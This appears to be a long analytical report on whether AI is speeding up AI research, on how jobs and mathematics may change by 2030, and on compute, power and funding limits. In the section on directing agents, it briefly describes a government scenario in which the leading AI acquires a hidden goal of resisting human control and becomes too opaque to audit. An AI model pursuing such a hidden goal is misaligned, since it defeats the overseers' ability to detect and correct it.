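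METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers don't all agree. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

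Lifland and colleagues got their figure of 1.7 for how much AI now speeds up AI progress by combining METR's doubling of the pace with the 80% of it that METR attributes to AI. Two methods give roughly this number. In proportional terms, 80% of a doubling is $2^{0.8}$, or 1.74. Starting from the measured 1.9 and crediting AI with 80% of the extra 0.9 gives 1.72. The table uses the proportional method to show how much other inputs would change the figure.

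| Overall pace | AI causes 50% | AI causes 80% | AI causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 times | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.4 |
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.74 | 2 |
| 3 times | 1.73 | 2.41 | 3 |

The 80% is the weakest step. Uncertainty about the pace changes the result more, but the pace comes from published scores with a stated interval, and anyone can check it again as new models appear. The 80% is a guess. The main evidence for it isn't public, and nobody can test it by rerunning 2026 at Anthropic without AI. Much of Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 depends on the 80%. At 1.7, they estimate, the real acceleration is five months ahead of the one in the *AI 2027* scenario, but at the 1.31 that follows from the figure for all developers, it would be much less surprising.

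One way to check the 1.7 is to calculate how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work, as Cotra (2026) does in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. AI improves through growth in training compute and better software. If each normally supplies half the progress and compute grows no faster than before, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. If software normally supplies two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast.

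Better software takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, making software progress 2.5 or 3 times as fast requires labour to speed up by the square of that number, or about 6 to 9 times. Cotra allows for a somewhat wider range, then raises the estimate to about 10 because months of fast progress have already used up the easier ideas. A factor of 10 means each researcher does ten days of work in one day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would duplicate each other's work and wait for one another.

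Staff at Anthropic informally report a factor of about 12, which is consistent with this. But people are poor judges of their own speed. METR's 2025 trial found that experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Part of the slowdown came from inexperience with the tools, which Anthropic's staff don't share, but the study is still a reason to discount their estimate.

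Kwa's July estimate gives a lower answer under the same steps. If researchers were 2.8 times as productive, software would improve about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress would be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast, which is close to METR's figure for all developers. Kwa used code from the spring and assumed that AI gave no help outside coding, so the true productivity gain in October was probably higher. Still, for researchers to be ten times as productive by then would have required a very steep rise, or a lot of help with the parts of research that are not code.

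### Whether the loop keeps accelerating

Even if METR is right about AI's contribution so far, the feedback loop may still weaken. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence.

Davidson finds that the link in the loop from AI capability to research labour is stronger than he had thought, because a moderate gain in capability has recently produced a large gain in labour. More labour has also produced faster progress even though compute did not grow any faster, which counts against economists' strictest views of bottlenecks. But compute could become a tighter constraint later, once labour is no longer scarce. Some better methods may also only work, or only become discoverable, at larger scales of training,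 and then AI researchers would have to wait for larger computers.

The last link, from research effort back to capability, is the hardest to judge. Part of the recent speed-up came from methods such as reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for a while. In the model's terms, $b$ may have been unusually low, and a period of easy discoveries is weak evidence about the period after it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted much of the analysis behind that judgement. Davidson concludes that progress may or may not keep accelerating, and expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast even if it doesn't.

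AI is also still some way from fully automating AI research. METR found that AI can't yet make major advances on its own in the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life" and thought it might soon. The remaining human work includes what AI researchers call research taste, the ability to choose experiments that are likely to be informative. If the 80% in the bottleneck calculation is engineering and the 20% is taste, when AI can choose experiments well matters more than any further gain in coding speed.

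### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's statements have moved closer to METR's. In April Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Mythos Preview that the effect of AI was well short of a sustained doubling and was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

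In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a true figure above two plausible. Using numbers from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

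According to Cotra, that threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration has to be plausibly due to AI. In an investor filing in early November, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this condition. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the condition, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. What it had observed from current models did not meet the condition.

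Cotra reads METR's report as showing that the observed pace had already crossed the threshold. The two positions are closer than they look, because the company's threshold uses the fastest earlier period as its baseline, while METR uses the average from March 2024 to October 2025. The same progress is a smaller multiple of a faster baseline. The company's statement is good evidence that people with access to the hidden data expect further acceleration, but it doesn't add a new measurement of the current pace.

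By contrast, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report on the model of that name, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the lab, although AI is automating some components. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reports that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

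These findings fit the bottleneck calculation well. If a person must take part in almost nine out of ten changes, that person's time limits the pace, however quickly AI writes the code. The findings also show that a large share of AI-written code, which companies often announce, is poor evidence of acceleration.

In an interview published on November 29, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which includes much of the component-level help in the October report. The lab may also have sped up since that report. But the October finding is based on an index and records of code changes,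 while the interview gives no figure, so the report deserves more weight for now.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind could both be describing their own work correctly, because one company may have better models for research or have reorganised more of its work around them. Acceleration at one leading company is enough to change forecasts of the most capable AI in 2030, but forecasts of how many companies will offer such AI, and at what price, also depend on whether the others catch up.

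### Signs to look for by the end of 2027

A strengthening loop requires the pace of progress to keep rising. By dprkay's reading of METR's chart, Anthropic's scores now rise by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. Another 29 points over the next year would mean that the pace had held steady. If the pace doubled again over the year, the gain would be about 42 points. The two paths would differ by less than one point after three months and by about three after six, so a single impressive release in early 2027 would be weak evidence for either.

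| What to look at | If the loop is strengthening | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark gains, with compute growing no faster | larger in each half-year than in the last | steady or shrinking |
| Researchers' speed with AI | rises, and overall progress speeds up too | rises, but progress stays at the same pace |
| AI's part in training new models | AI completes important parts without help | people still steer most changes |
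| Other developers | the 1.4 for all developers moves towards 2 or beyond | the acceleration stays at Anthropic |

The comparison between researchers' speed and overall progress is the most informative because it bears directly on $a$ and $b$. Cotra explains that AI has to help researchers more and more just to hold the new pace as ideas get harder to find. If Anthropic staff report a factor of 25 instead of 12 next autumn and the models still gain 29 points a year, the extra help is only making up for harder problems.

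A flat index would be harder to interpret than a rising one, because scores could level off while the loop strengthens. Models increasingly score near the top of Anthropic's benchmarks, and Kinniment and colleagues find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The amount of compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance would be a better measure, since it has no top score and comes close to measuring $S$ itself. The evidence Anthropic redacted includes estimates of algorithmic progress, so outsiders could learn more from a second assessment that published them than from another year of benchmark records.

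## Skills that matter if progress continues or speeds up

With steady progress, AI could do most remote work by 2030. Good professionals would still do some things better than AI, so employers would have a reason to pay for their ability. If AI also speeds up its own development, it could outperform experts at nearly all cognitive tasks by 2030. Any demand for people in cognitive work would then have to come from legal requirements, trust or a preference for dealing with a person.

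### When AI can do most remote work

The Government Office for Science gives AI the same capability score, 3 out of 5, in two of its scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In both, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks, writes all code and completes projects that could take an experienced person a month or longer. People usually still set its overall direction.

The two scenarios differ in what happens to workers. In Augmented Growth, which scores 2 for displacement, people review AI's output, deal with clients and set strategy, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, which scores 4, agents carry out whole projects alone and only half of the people they replace find new work. The narratives give several reasons for the difference:

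| | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of AI | scarce compute forces firms to choose where to use it | an AI replacement is much cheaper than a person |
| Legal risk | firms limit what agents may do alone | competition from AI-based start-ups pushes firms to accept the risk |
| Higher productivity | most firms produce more | most firms cut roles that people can do remotely |
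| Timing | the labour market has time to adapt | large, sudden changes from 2029 |
| Consumer spending | rises with wages | falls with wages and employment |

The last row reinforces the others. When office workers earn more, they spend more on building work and restaurants, which creates jobs that AI barely affects. When they lose their jobs, that demand shrinks. However, the office chose the level of displacement in each scenario before writing the rest of it. The table therefore lists conditions under which people could stay involved, but it isn't evidence that they will.

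The World Economic Forum attributes the difference between its two scenarios of fast AI progress to training. In Supercharged Progress, most workers can use AI well, and they oversee hundreds of "digital employees". In The Age of Displacement, most workers lack this skill, technology does more than half of all work tasks, and a shortage of skilled staff leads some businesses to leave decisions to AI agents with little or no oversight.

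Training more people would keep people involved if the Forum is right, but it would help much less if the British office is right that firms remove capable people to save money. The British explanation is more convincing for remote work. When an AI replacement costs a fraction of a salary, even a well-trained supervisor has to improve the results enough to cover their own pay.

### Four workers at this level

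Software developers have the least protection. AI writes all the code, and no law requires a person to write or approve most software. The remaining work is to find out what a client needs, connect AI to the client's old systems and judge whether the result is good enough. People keep this work because clients trust them and because they do it better than AI, an advantage that shrinks with each new model.

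Some employers already expect this change. *TCS bets on 8,900 AI deployment engineers to defend India's IT services* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that India's largest IT services firm plans to turn 1% to 1.5% of its workforce into engineers who deploy AI for clients. At least 98% of its employees would still need other work. Technical people could also audit AI companies. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) finds that too few people have the right skills to staff the independent auditing bodies that some lawmakers want. A proposal in Massachusetts would give these bodies early access to models and the power to question developers. The number of auditing jobs depends on whether such laws pass, and it will probably be small compared with the number of programmers.

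Lawyers lose most of their research and drafting work. They keep court appearances, signatures and legal responsibility because the law requires a lawyer for these, and they keep difficult conversations with clients, which depend on trust. Demand for lawyers could rise for a time. In Transformation Economy, anyone can produce expert legal documents, and institutions can't cope with the volume. If courts receive far more claims, people will need more lawyers to argue them, unless the courts automate too. Senior lawyers would benefit most, because in this scenario demand for experienced experts holds up while entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors.

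Nurses hand over notes, rotas, routine questions and much of their care planning to AI. They still wash and lift patients, give injections and calm those who are frightened, mainly because these tasks need physical presence and trust. Robots remain uncommon outside industry at this level of AI progress. Registration rules also give nurses legal protection. Electricians hand over quotes, paperwork and circuit design, but they still have to reach the cable behind the wall and, in many places, need a licence to certify the work.

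Nurses and electricians can keep nearly all their tasks and still see their pay change, because their pay depends on what happens to developers and lawyers. In Augmented Growth, prosperous office workers order new kitchens, which creates work for electricians. In Transformation Economy, the office expects displaced workers to move eventually into care, hospitality and construction at much lower wages. AI has the same abilities in both scenarios, so electricians cannot predict from AI capability alone whether their pay will rise or fall.

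### When AI outperforms the experts

Take-Off is the British scenario for the second level. From 2029, the leading AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, learn continuously and very rarely make mistakes. They displace more workers than in any other scenario. None of the Forum's scenarios reaches this level.

The table applies the scenario's assumptions to the same four workers.

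| | What AI also takes over | What remains | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | deciding what to build, judging the result | formal approval, where a client insists on a person | trust |
| Lawyer | strategy, judgement, most negotiation | signatures, court appearances, some clients | law, trust |
| Nurse | assessing patients, deciding what care they need | hands-on care, company | physical presence, trust, law |
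| Electrician | diagnosing faults, planning the job | the manual work, certification | physical presence, law |

Manual skill is the only ability left in the last column. The lawyer may still sign documents, but the office expects people who approve AI's recommendations to "rubber-stamp" nearly all of them without fully understanding what they approve. The client then pays for the lawyer's licence, and ten years of legal judgement add little value.

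AI removes the expert part of a nurse's or electrician's job and leaves the physical part. An AI system that can see through a phone camera could tell a beginner which wire to test and what the reading means. This would put downward pressure on pay, as happened with Autor and Thompson's inventory clerks, and the effect would depend heavily on licensing rules. Many more newcomers could compete with electricians if the law let them work under AI guidance after three months instead of requiring a long apprenticeship.

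Jobs that require physical presence are also less protected in Take-Off, where robots handle complex tasks in many industries. The office still expects employment in physical and face-to-face work to be comparatively stable in 2030, because liability, safety standards and cost slow the adoption of robots.

In the scenario, one unusual market for cognitive skills remains. AI companies pay people to record their screens while they solve tasks that are still difficult for AI. The companies use the recordings as training data, which helps to end the demand for those skills.

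### Directing agents

Learning to direct AI agents, as students are often advised to do, is useful only as long as people direct agents better than AI does. Even in Augmented Growth, agents plan, delegate and check each other's work, so people no longer allocate tasks. They contribute by choosing goals and catching mistakes.

The value of catching mistakes depends on how good AI is. Suppose AI makes the right decision with probability $p$. A supervisor corrects a share $s$ of its wrong decisions, but wrongly overrides a share $f$ of its right ones. Supervision improves the results only if

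$$s\,(1-p) > f\,p$$

If a supervisor catches half of AI's mistakes and AI is right 90% of the time, the supervisor does more harm than good by spoiling more than one in 18 of its right decisions. The limit falls to about one in 200 when AI is right 99% of the time, and one in 2,000 at 99.9%. The remaining mistakes are probably also harder to notice, so the supervisor would catch a smaller share of them. A sensible supervisor would therefore intervene less and less, as people do in Transformation Economy, and eventually any intervention would do more harm than good.

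This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but some are worse than others. In Take-Off, the leading AI system has acquired a hidden goal of resisting human control, and anyone who could prove this would prevent far more harm than an ordinary supervisor. But by then the system's reasoning is too opaque to verify. People who know how to audit AI can do the most good before systems become that opaque.

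Firms may not need many people to direct AI agents. If one person oversees a hundred agents, each as productive as a worker, a firm has to produce a hundred times as much to keep all its staff as directors.

In Supercharged Progress, the pay premium for workers with AI skills nearly doubles, from 56% to about 110%, while wages fall sharply in most sectors. Because the premium is relative to other workers' pay, workers with AI skills also earn less than before if that pay falls by more than about a quarter.

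### Moving into care

People who follow the advice to choose work that needs a human being could still face falling wages or a shortage of jobs. In the Forum's first scenario, care and hospitality remain largely human, but wages there slowly fall because more people compete for the jobs. In The Age of Displacement, there are not enough of these jobs for everyone who has lost other work, and AI and robots begin to take over some of the tasks too.

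A job can therefore be safe from AI and still get worse. Registered nurses' pay should hold up longer than care assistants' pay because nurses need years of training. Governments and insurers also pay for much of the care people receive. If displaced workers pay less tax, that money may become scarce just as more people look for care jobs.

### Mathematics after the flood of proofs

Research mathematicians are among the first professionals to see AI do their most prestigious work better than they can. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that apparently no human had yet understood more than a few of the proofs, if any. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked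 towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the paper containing the proof impossible to read without AI, and used OpenAI's Astra to gather claims scattered throughout it.

In November, the number theorist Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that he had completed with Claude in about six weeks. The Chinese outlet DeepTech reported in *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of code, which a computer has checked but people do not yet understand. A month before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would solve the problem together around 2050. Aaronson (2026) reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on November 23.

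Three MIT graduate students had meanwhile surveyed 268 early-career mathematicians at nearly 60 institutions. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives the main results:

| Question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | about 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenured job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
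| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Eighty-six respondents would be "very unhappy" if AI solved a problem they were working on, and 6 would be "very happy". Even so, DeepTech reports that over 60% buy AI subscriptions with their own money and that about 17% pay $200 a month, mostly out of fear of falling behind.

The survey asked whether the chance of staying had changed, so the 70% figure counts someone who went from 90% to 85% the same as someone who has decided to quit. The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and spread informally, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. But the students finished it before the Riemann proof, so the mood may have worsened since.

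### Testing whether authors understand their work

AI-assisted papers have also overwhelmed the institutions that judge mathematicians. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the two years before 2027. For 2027, its organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600, and perhaps many more without new rules. The public list has 1,665, even though the rules limit each author to five.

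STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but authors must disclose substantial use, give their names and make their papers public. They must also submit a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk.

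Watching all 1,665 videos once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. This check is quick compared with reading the papers, but it is incomplete because only one author has to appear, and the others may understand little of the paper.

Universities have a similar problem when they hire. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, explains why the usual evidence has become less reliable. Theorists list authors alphabetically, so a paper doesn't show who did what. Candidates will word their statements about AI use carefully once committees judge them on it, and AI now seems to write many recommendation letters. He endorses a proposal by a group of theory faculty that committees consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three from then on. Committees would also test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands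 the works, for example with a blackboard talk.

The limit of three papers has precedents. Huiberts notes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European hiring committees already ask for three papers, and that German and Dutch funders also judge applicants on a few selected publications. The greater emphasis on testing understanding is newer. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Etingof and Gerovitch of MIT would go further and rely more on discussion, oral examinations and collaborative work, in graduate education as well as hiring.

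Software may be able to run part of such a test. *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates an exam from a paper and marks the author's answers. In a trial with 31 researchers, its scores distinguished papers the participants had written from papers they had not, with an AUC of 0.90. This means that a randomly chosen exam on a participant's own paper would have a higher score than a randomly chosen exam on another paper about 90% of the time. The result is promising, but a hiring committee has the harder task of distinguishing an author who did the research from one who let AI do it and then studied the paper.

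### Is understanding useful, or only a signal?

An employer may value understanding because it helps with teaching or research, or because it suggests that a candidate has some other ability. A candidate who let AI write a paper and then studied it for a month could pass a blackboard test. The test would still serve a department that wants someone who understands the subject, but it would be very weak evidence that the candidate can find proofs.

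STOC's video serves both purposes. The committee wants speakers who can answer questions at the conference, but the video works mainly as a filter. Reviewers don't have to watch it, though they may reject a paper solely because of a poor talk. Even an excellent talk can't make up for a proof missing from the paper. The organisers also won't publish the video, which they probably would if they valued the explanations for their own sake.

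Etingof and Gerovitch make the best case that understanding has lasting uses. They expect society to need mathematicians to pose and prioritise questions, interpret AI's results, apply them and teach. Computer-checked proofs add the task of checking the theorem's formal statement. The computer checks the proof, but Gasarch (2026) points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that someone may have translated the theorem into code incorrectly. A person who understands the subject can compare the formal statement with the intended one, which is much quicker than reading millions of lines of proof.

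AI may take over these tasks too. Gasarch predicts that people will write readable versions of the new proofs, but he also reports that Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) warns that anyone who expects AI to be inherently unable to pose problems, explain results or build theories will be disappointed. Etingof and Gerovitch accept that AI may eventually pose better questions than people. Their argument from usefulness is therefore strong while people still choose the questions, even if AI can do most remote work, but much weaker once AI outperforms the experts.

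Using tests of understanding as a signal doesn't solve this problem. Departments have reason to look for people who judge research problems well only while human judgement improves the research. After that, even an accurate test would identify people with an ability that departments no longer need.

Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, considers mathematics a human practice by definition, so people's understanding is part of the goal, and a proof that nobody understands doesn't achieve it. If he is right, AI can't replace mathematicians however capable it becomes, just as a car can't replace a runner in a race. Someone would still have to pay them, but mathematics has some protection because, as Etingof and Gerovitch note, donors have endowed a noticeable share of its positions specifically for the subject.

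Developers and lawyers have no such endowments. Few clients would pay more for payroll software or a lease just because a person understood it. Clients may pay to have someone who understands the work as a precaution, since even in Augmented Growth many workers depend entirely on AI and struggle when it fails. That demand will last only as long as AI fails often enough to worry them and people can still fix the failures.

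## What could slow progress down: compute, power, money, ideas and law

AI may not keep improving as fast as it has. Developers could run short of chips, electricity, money or new ideas, and a law or an agreement among them could hold them back. The best AI could then stop improving (a stall), improve more slowly (a slowdown), or stop for a while and then resume its old pace (a delay), which would push back every later milestone by the length of the pause.

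The table shows how much the difference matters by 2030. It starts from METR's time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and assumes that the horizon doubles every four months unless something interferes.

| What happens | Horizon in June 2030 |
|---|---|
| No interference | 98,000 hours |
| Delay of one year | 12,300 hours |
| Slowdown from February 2026, each doubling 30% longer than the last | 800 hours |
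| Stall from December 2026 | 68 hours |

The one-year delay costs three doublings. The slowdown is barely noticeable at first but costs about seven.

The stall after 2025 that the OECD paper described did not happen. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 174 in November 2026. Progress could still stall in 2027 or later.

### Compute and power

The usual starting point is a 2024 study, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, which Hobbs and colleagues also rely on. It concluded that developers could probably keep enlarging their training runs about fourfold a year. By 2030 a single run could then use 2 × 10²⁹ operations (individual calculations), about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each possible limit would allow:

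| Limit | Largest training run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at several linked sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Supply of chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Time for steps that have to run in sequence | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit developers reach. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training used 4 × 10²⁵ operations and 27 megawatts. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 5,000 times larger. But chips should be four times as efficient by 2030, simpler arithmetic should halve the power needed, and spreading the work over three times as many days would cut it to a third. Power would then rise about 200-fold, to some 6 gigawatts, roughly the output of six nuclear reactors.

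Since then, the largest training runs seem to have grown more slowly than this. The highest estimate in Epoch AI's database, as charted by Our World in Data, is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for GPT-6 Astra. That is 47 times as many as for GPT-4, which OpenAI released three and a half years earlier, so the record grew about threefold a year. At that rate, the largest run at the end of 2030 would use about 10²⁹ operations, half of what Epoch AI thought feasible. The estimate is rough, and the database has no figure for about half of its notable models, including many of the newest.

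The leading companies' total compute has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a list of its recent findings, estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

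Electricity could slow AI progress sooner. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, Enlit World reported in April, so AI facilities would need roughly 44 gigawatts more continuous power by 2030.

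A 6-gigawatt training run would fit easily within the 44 gigawatts of extra electricity that the IEA expects AI to need worldwide, but OpenAI's growth would not if it continued at its recent pace. According to Epoch AI, the company had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025 and forecast a "low double-digit" figure for 2027. If it reached 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027 and then grew 2.5-fold a year, it would have 75 gigawatts by the end of 2029. Even if it used only 60% of that capacity on average, it would need all 44 gigawatts. Unless the world builds power for AI much faster than the IEA projects, the leading companies' growth will slow well before 2030.

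The IEA names slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging as the main obstacles. Packaging joins processors and memory into one unit. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned projects far exceed what the grids can now support, and the agency expects that companies will not complete all of them.

A shortage of one input can leave the others idle. Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, warned in October 2025 that the company might have chips in storage that it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power, as quoted in Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity*. By February 2026 Intel's chief, Lip-Bu Tan, expected no relief until 2028. Alderson's *Is the AI compute crunch here* also predicts serious shortages until new chip factories open in 2028, and reports that the price of one common type of memory rose from $110 to $415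 between May and December 2025. In response, TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

Developers can work around some power constraints by spreading a training run over several sites, each with its own grid connection. They can also get more from the chips they have. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

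A compute shortage may affect customers before researchers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, was growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing 3.4-fold. It expected the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to switch to smaller ones. That would slow adoption. It would also slow progress in capability if companies moved chips from research to serving paying customers.

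### Money

Spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and already takes most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies leading construction. Once OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer expand by taking a larger share of the world's compute, growing their compute fourfold each year would require this spending to more than double annually. If spending doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI has dramatically accelerated the economy by then.

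Investors became less confident in the autumn of 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*). 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that an index of chip companies had lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

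OpenAI's revenue adds to the doubts. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". Many outlets had reported $70 billion in September, but that figure counted sales through partners in full, as Axios explained in October, so the $20 billion difference is not a fall in revenue.

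OpenAI's third-quarter figures are more informative than two flat months. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) reports that revenue had almost tripled in a year and that the adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so OpenAI was spending about $2.10 for every dollar it took in. Customers clearly want the product, but investors are covering more than half of the company's costs.

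A fall in share prices would take a year or more to affect the best AI models. Companies would first find it harder to borrow and to sell new shares. They would then order fewer chips and cancel data centres they had not started building, but they would probably finish most of those already under construction. Chips would keep arriving, and developers would train models on them for years.

The next table estimates how much compute the world would have at different levels of spending. It assumes that the stock triples in 2026, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, that chips give 30% more computing power per dollar each year, and that no chips wear out.

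| Spending on chips from 2027 | Compute after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows enough to triple the stock every year | 3 times | 9 times | 81 times |
| Stays at the 2026 level | 1.9 times | 3.0 times | 6.4 times |
| Halves, then stays there | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 3.7 times |

Even if spending halved, the world would have almost four times as much compute at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, though less than a twentieth of the amount in the first row. An investment crash would therefore slow progress without stalling it. Timing also matters, because a crash in 2029 would come too late to affect most of the chips used for 2030's models.

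A single company could run into trouble much faster. One that loses money and rents its chips might have to cut its research within months of losing its investors. But competitors could then rent those chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its rival xAI, according to Epoch AI. If OpenAI failed, the development of its own models would slow much more than progress at the frontier overall.

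### Ideas and data

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and its results improve along a curve known as a scaling law:

$$L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the average prediction error, $C$ is the compute, $E$ is the error that no model can avoid, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute removes only 11% of the avoidable error, and halving that error takes about a million times as much compute. Returns therefore diminish even when scaling works as expected, and developers have kept progress steady by multiplying compute every year. Hobbs and colleagues add that scaling laws are patterns in past data and do not guarantee that a lower prediction error will keep making models more useful.

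New data from OpenAI indicate that pretraining has not reached a plateau. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's measurements of log-perplexity, another name for prediction error. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The error for "chocolate" is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it after the first three words. Log-perplexity is the average of these errors over all the tokens in a text, and a lower value means better predictions.

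In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model assigned to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% of its value each year and now rises by about 17%. The calculation covers 13 models, all tested on code from OpenAI that was not in their training data.

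Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's perplexity measure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. So one source of progress can almost stop for years without AI stalling, provided that another takes over. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the data have weaknesses. The test set is small, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the period, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

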